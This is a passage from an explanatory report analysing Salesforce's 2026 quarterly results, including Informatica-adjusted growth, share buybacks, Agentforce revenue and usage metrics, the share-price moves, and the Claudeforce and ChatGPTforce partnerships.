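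Luria of DA Davidson was more sceptical. Much of the growth came from Informatica, a data management company Salesforce had bought in November 2025. Without it, Luria calculated, revenue had grown 6.4% at constant exchange rates, down from 8.7% in the quarter before. Growth in the existing business had therefore slowed in the same quarter that persuaded others the danger was over. Luria and the optimists could both be right, since orders come before revenue and strong orders in July should raise growth later.

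Robin Washington, the finance chief, also mentioned "headwinds and volatility" in selling licences for integration and analytics software. Home-made tools and pages generated by Claude are relatively close substitutes for these products. Her remark doesn't prove that AI was responsible, but early damage from AI would be likely to appear here.

Analysts had disagreed in the spring as well. Invezz's *Why Salesforce stock is surging today?* (2026), published on 15 May, reported that Morgan Stanley (price target $287), TD Cowen ($250) and JMP ($315) were positive. BMO and UBS had cut their targets over worries about adoption. TD Cowen kept its "Buy" rating that month, and its survey of Salesforce's partners later found that Agentforce had driven none of their recent bookings. A "Buy" rating means an analyst thinks the shares are cheap, and they can be cheap even when the company's AI products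 are selling slowly.

### The October quarter and the fall on 2 December

In the next quarter revenue grew faster and adjusted earnings beat analysts' forecast by a fifth, but the shares fell.

| Quarter to October | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.26 billion | $11.63 billion | +13% |
| Revenue without Informatica | $10.26 billion | $11.16 billion | +8.8% |
| Net income | $2.09 billion | $2.03 billion | −2.5% |
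| Earnings per share | $2.19 | $2.47 | +13% |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $3.25 | $4.14 | +27% |

The 2025 figures come from Constellation Research's *Salesforce delivers strong Q3 as Agentforce, Data 360 surge* (2025). Informatica contributed $470 million in the 2026 quarter and nothing in the 2025 quarter, because Salesforce hadn't completed the purchase by then. Without Informatica, the 2026 total is $11.16 billion, 8.8% more than the 2025 quarter's $10.26 billion.

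That slightly overstates the existing business's growth. Salesforce completed its purchase of Fin during the quarter and expected to complete its purchase of Contentful. If the two brought in $50 million by the end of October, growth without acquisitions was about 8.3%. Either way, growth was clearly faster than the 6.4% of the July quarter, as Washington had predicted in August. It was no faster than the 8.7% of the spring, although Luria's percentages adjust for exchange rates and this one doesn't.

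#### Higher earnings per share from a smaller profit

Earnings per share rose because Salesforce had fewer shares. It had spent $25 billion on an accelerated buyback, in which a bank delivers most of the shares early and settles the final number later. 东方财富网's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13%* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of Salesforce's filing, reported that the deal retired 133 million shares, or 14% of the total. Salesforce therefore paid about $188 a share.

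Net income fell 2.5% from the previous year, but the number of shares fell about 14%, which accounts for the whole 13% increase in earnings per share (0.975 / 0.86 ≈ 1.13).

Adjusted profit per share rose 27%, partly because the buyback reduced the number of shares. Multiplying the per-share figure by the number of shares gives a total adjusted profit of about $3.4 billion, up roughly 10% from $3.1 billion a year earlier.

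Salesforce's core operations became more profitable. Xinhua reported that the operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, rose from 21.3% to 22.8%. Operating profit grew by about a fifth. Net income, which also reflects interest, tax and investment results, still fell, probably largely because of higher interest costs. Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment in equipment, dropped by a third to $1.47 billion. Analysts had expected $1.94 billion.

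#### A forecast that disappointed

Salesforce forecast revenue of $12.14 billion to $12.29 billion for the quarter to January 2027. Analysts had expected $12.34 billion, according to Wheatley, about 1% more than the middle of that range. The forecast for adjusted earnings, $3.39 to $3.41 a share, was about 4% below analysts' estimate. The shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading.

The forecast implies growth of 8% to 10%, down from 13%, mostly because Informatica will no longer add much to the growth rate. Salesforce already owned Informatica for most of the quarter that ended in January 2026, which is the quarter used for comparison. Without Informatica, growth in the October quarter was 8.8%, about the same pace as the forecast.

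Salesforce did quietly lower its expectations for the January quarter, though. Its October-quarter revenue was about $170 million above the midpoint of its forecast, but it raised the midpoint of its full-year forecast by only $75 million. That left about $95 million less for the January quarter than its August forecasts had implied. Exchange rates may account for nearly all of that reduction, because the full-year increase was $175 million at constant rates.

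The forecast for contracted revenue was more worrying. Salesforce's current remaining performance obligation, the revenue it has under contract for the next 12 months, grew 14% in both the July and October quarters, and the company expects growth of 9% in the January quarter. The Informatica comparison explains part of this drop too, but analysts knew about it and still expected 11%. It isn't clear from the forecast whether customers wanted fewer seats, negotiated lower prices or just put off signing.

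### Agentforce revenue and usage

Salesforce's AI products are growing quickly from a small base. Agentforce's annual recurring revenue was $540 million in October 2025, according to the investment site Alpha Spread. It reached $1.2 billion in April 2026 and more than $1.5 billion in July, when it was more than 240% higher than a year earlier.

Agentforce brings in $1.5 billion a year, about 3% of Salesforce's revenue. It added roughly $1.1 billion over the year to July, enough to raise total revenue by about 2.6%. That would be a substantial part of the 6.4% growth Luria calculated if customers didn't pay for Agentforce with money they would otherwise have spent on seats, but Salesforce's figures don't show whether they did.

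The trend is hard to read because Salesforce has changed what it counts. Some of the rise from $1.2 billion may come from adding Headless 360 and Slackbot in August. Semjonova reported in *Salesforce Stock Shoots Up 14% After Strong Q2 Earnings* that sales of premium packages containing Agentforce more than doubled from one quarter to the next. When a customer buys seats and AI at one price, Salesforce has to decide how to split that price between them.

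Salesforce often quotes a larger figure that combines Agentforce with Data 360. It rose from $1.4 billion in October 2025 to almost $3.9 billion in July 2026. Without Agentforce, it rose from about $0.9 billion to $2.4 billion. Salesforce bought Informatica during that time and probably counts some of its subscriptions in this figure, so much of the increase may come from the acquisition.

The names of Salesforce's revenue lines add to the confusion. Salesforce divides this financial year's results into "Agentforce Apps" and "Data 360, Platform & Other", according to the stock news site Circlo. If those two lines cover nearly all of the company's revenue, Agentforce Apps must consist mostly of ordinary sales and service software.

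By the summer of 2026, Salesforce had changed its headline measure of usage from tokens to Agentic Work Units, which are tasks that its AI agents and features handle. In its results for the October 2025 quarter, Salesforce (2025) announced that Agentforce had passed 3.2 trillion tokens. For the July 2026 quarter, it reported 3.2 billion Agentic Work Units, up 97% from the quarter before.

Salesforce then revised the new measure. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) reported 7.2 billion tasks in the October quarter, compared with 4 billion in an earlier period "on a restated basis". The earlier period is most likely the July quarter. If so, usage grew 80%. Comparing 7.2 billion with the 3.2 billion originally published would give 125%, but more than a third of that apparent growth would come from the revision.

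Task counts are a better measure of value than token counts, because a model can use many tokens and accomplish nothing. But tasks vary in size. When Claude cancelled 12 bookings at Ozil's fictitious resort, the work could count as one task or twelve, and neither count would measure whether the guests got their refunds. Revenue from customers who renew is a better guide to value than tasks or tokens.

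### Salesforce's share price in 2026

Salesforce's shares spent most of the year well below where they started.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Compared with the start of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Start of January | About $264 | – |
| Spring, before the May results | $182 | −31% |
| Late July | About $163 | −38% |
| 26 August, before the results | $206 | −22% |
| 27 August, at the close | $252 | −4% |

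The January price is calculated from SiliconANGLE's report that the shares were down 22% for the year on 26 August, and the late July price from Wallstreetcn's report that they rose 26% in the month before the results. Semjonova put the monthly rise at 18%, which would make the late July price about $174.

On either figure, the recovery began before Claudeforce. Salesforce's shares have also moved with the rest of the industry. In the spring, Circlo attributed a one-day rise of 3% partly to good results from other software companies, Atlassian, Twilio and Five9. On 27 August, the next largest gainers were four cybersecurity companies, Palo Alto Networks (13.8%), Rubrik (11.3%), SentinelOne (10.9%) and Fortinet (10.2%). 24/7 Wall St. suspected a shared cause for the cybersecurity gains. The same improvement in mood may have contributed to Salesforce's 22.5% rise, although its own news obviously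 accounted for most of it.

### Why none of this isolates Claudeforce

The July quarter ended almost four weeks before Salesforce announced Claudeforce, so those results include no income from the new plugin. The plugin was in a pilot until 15 September, then in beta for the last six and a half weeks of the October quarter. Neither company has published how many customers used it or what they paid.

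Even a successful plugin would have had too small an effect to notice in Salesforce's total revenue. In the example from the section on money, a team of 100 sellers that doubled its use of Claude paid Salesforce an extra $4,000 a month, or $12,000 a quarter. At those invented prices, Salesforce would need about 9,700 such teams, with almost a million sellers, to raise its quarterly revenue by 1%.

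The share price is also hard to interpret, because on 26 August investors learned about Claudeforce, the quarter's results, a higher forecast and a $2.6 billion gain on investments within a few hours. Benzinga reported that Luria credited the jump to the results, the partnership and signs of rising AI use. Some of the partnership's effect may also have come earlier, since Semjonova mentioned weeks of rumours about the product.

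On 2 December, Salesforce again announced a major AI partnership alongside its results, this time ChatGPTforce, and its shares fell. The most obvious difference from August was the forecast, which was above analysts' expectations then and below them in December. Two announcements are very little evidence, but they suggest investors cared more about Salesforce's expected sales than about which assistant could read its records.

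Salesforce could provide much better evidence by publishing how seats, API use and total spending changed at customers who adopted the plugin and at similar customers who didn't. If seats fell but total spending rose among adopters, its plan to earn money from agents would be working. If both fell, Benioff's critics would have been right about the threat he left out of his August answer.
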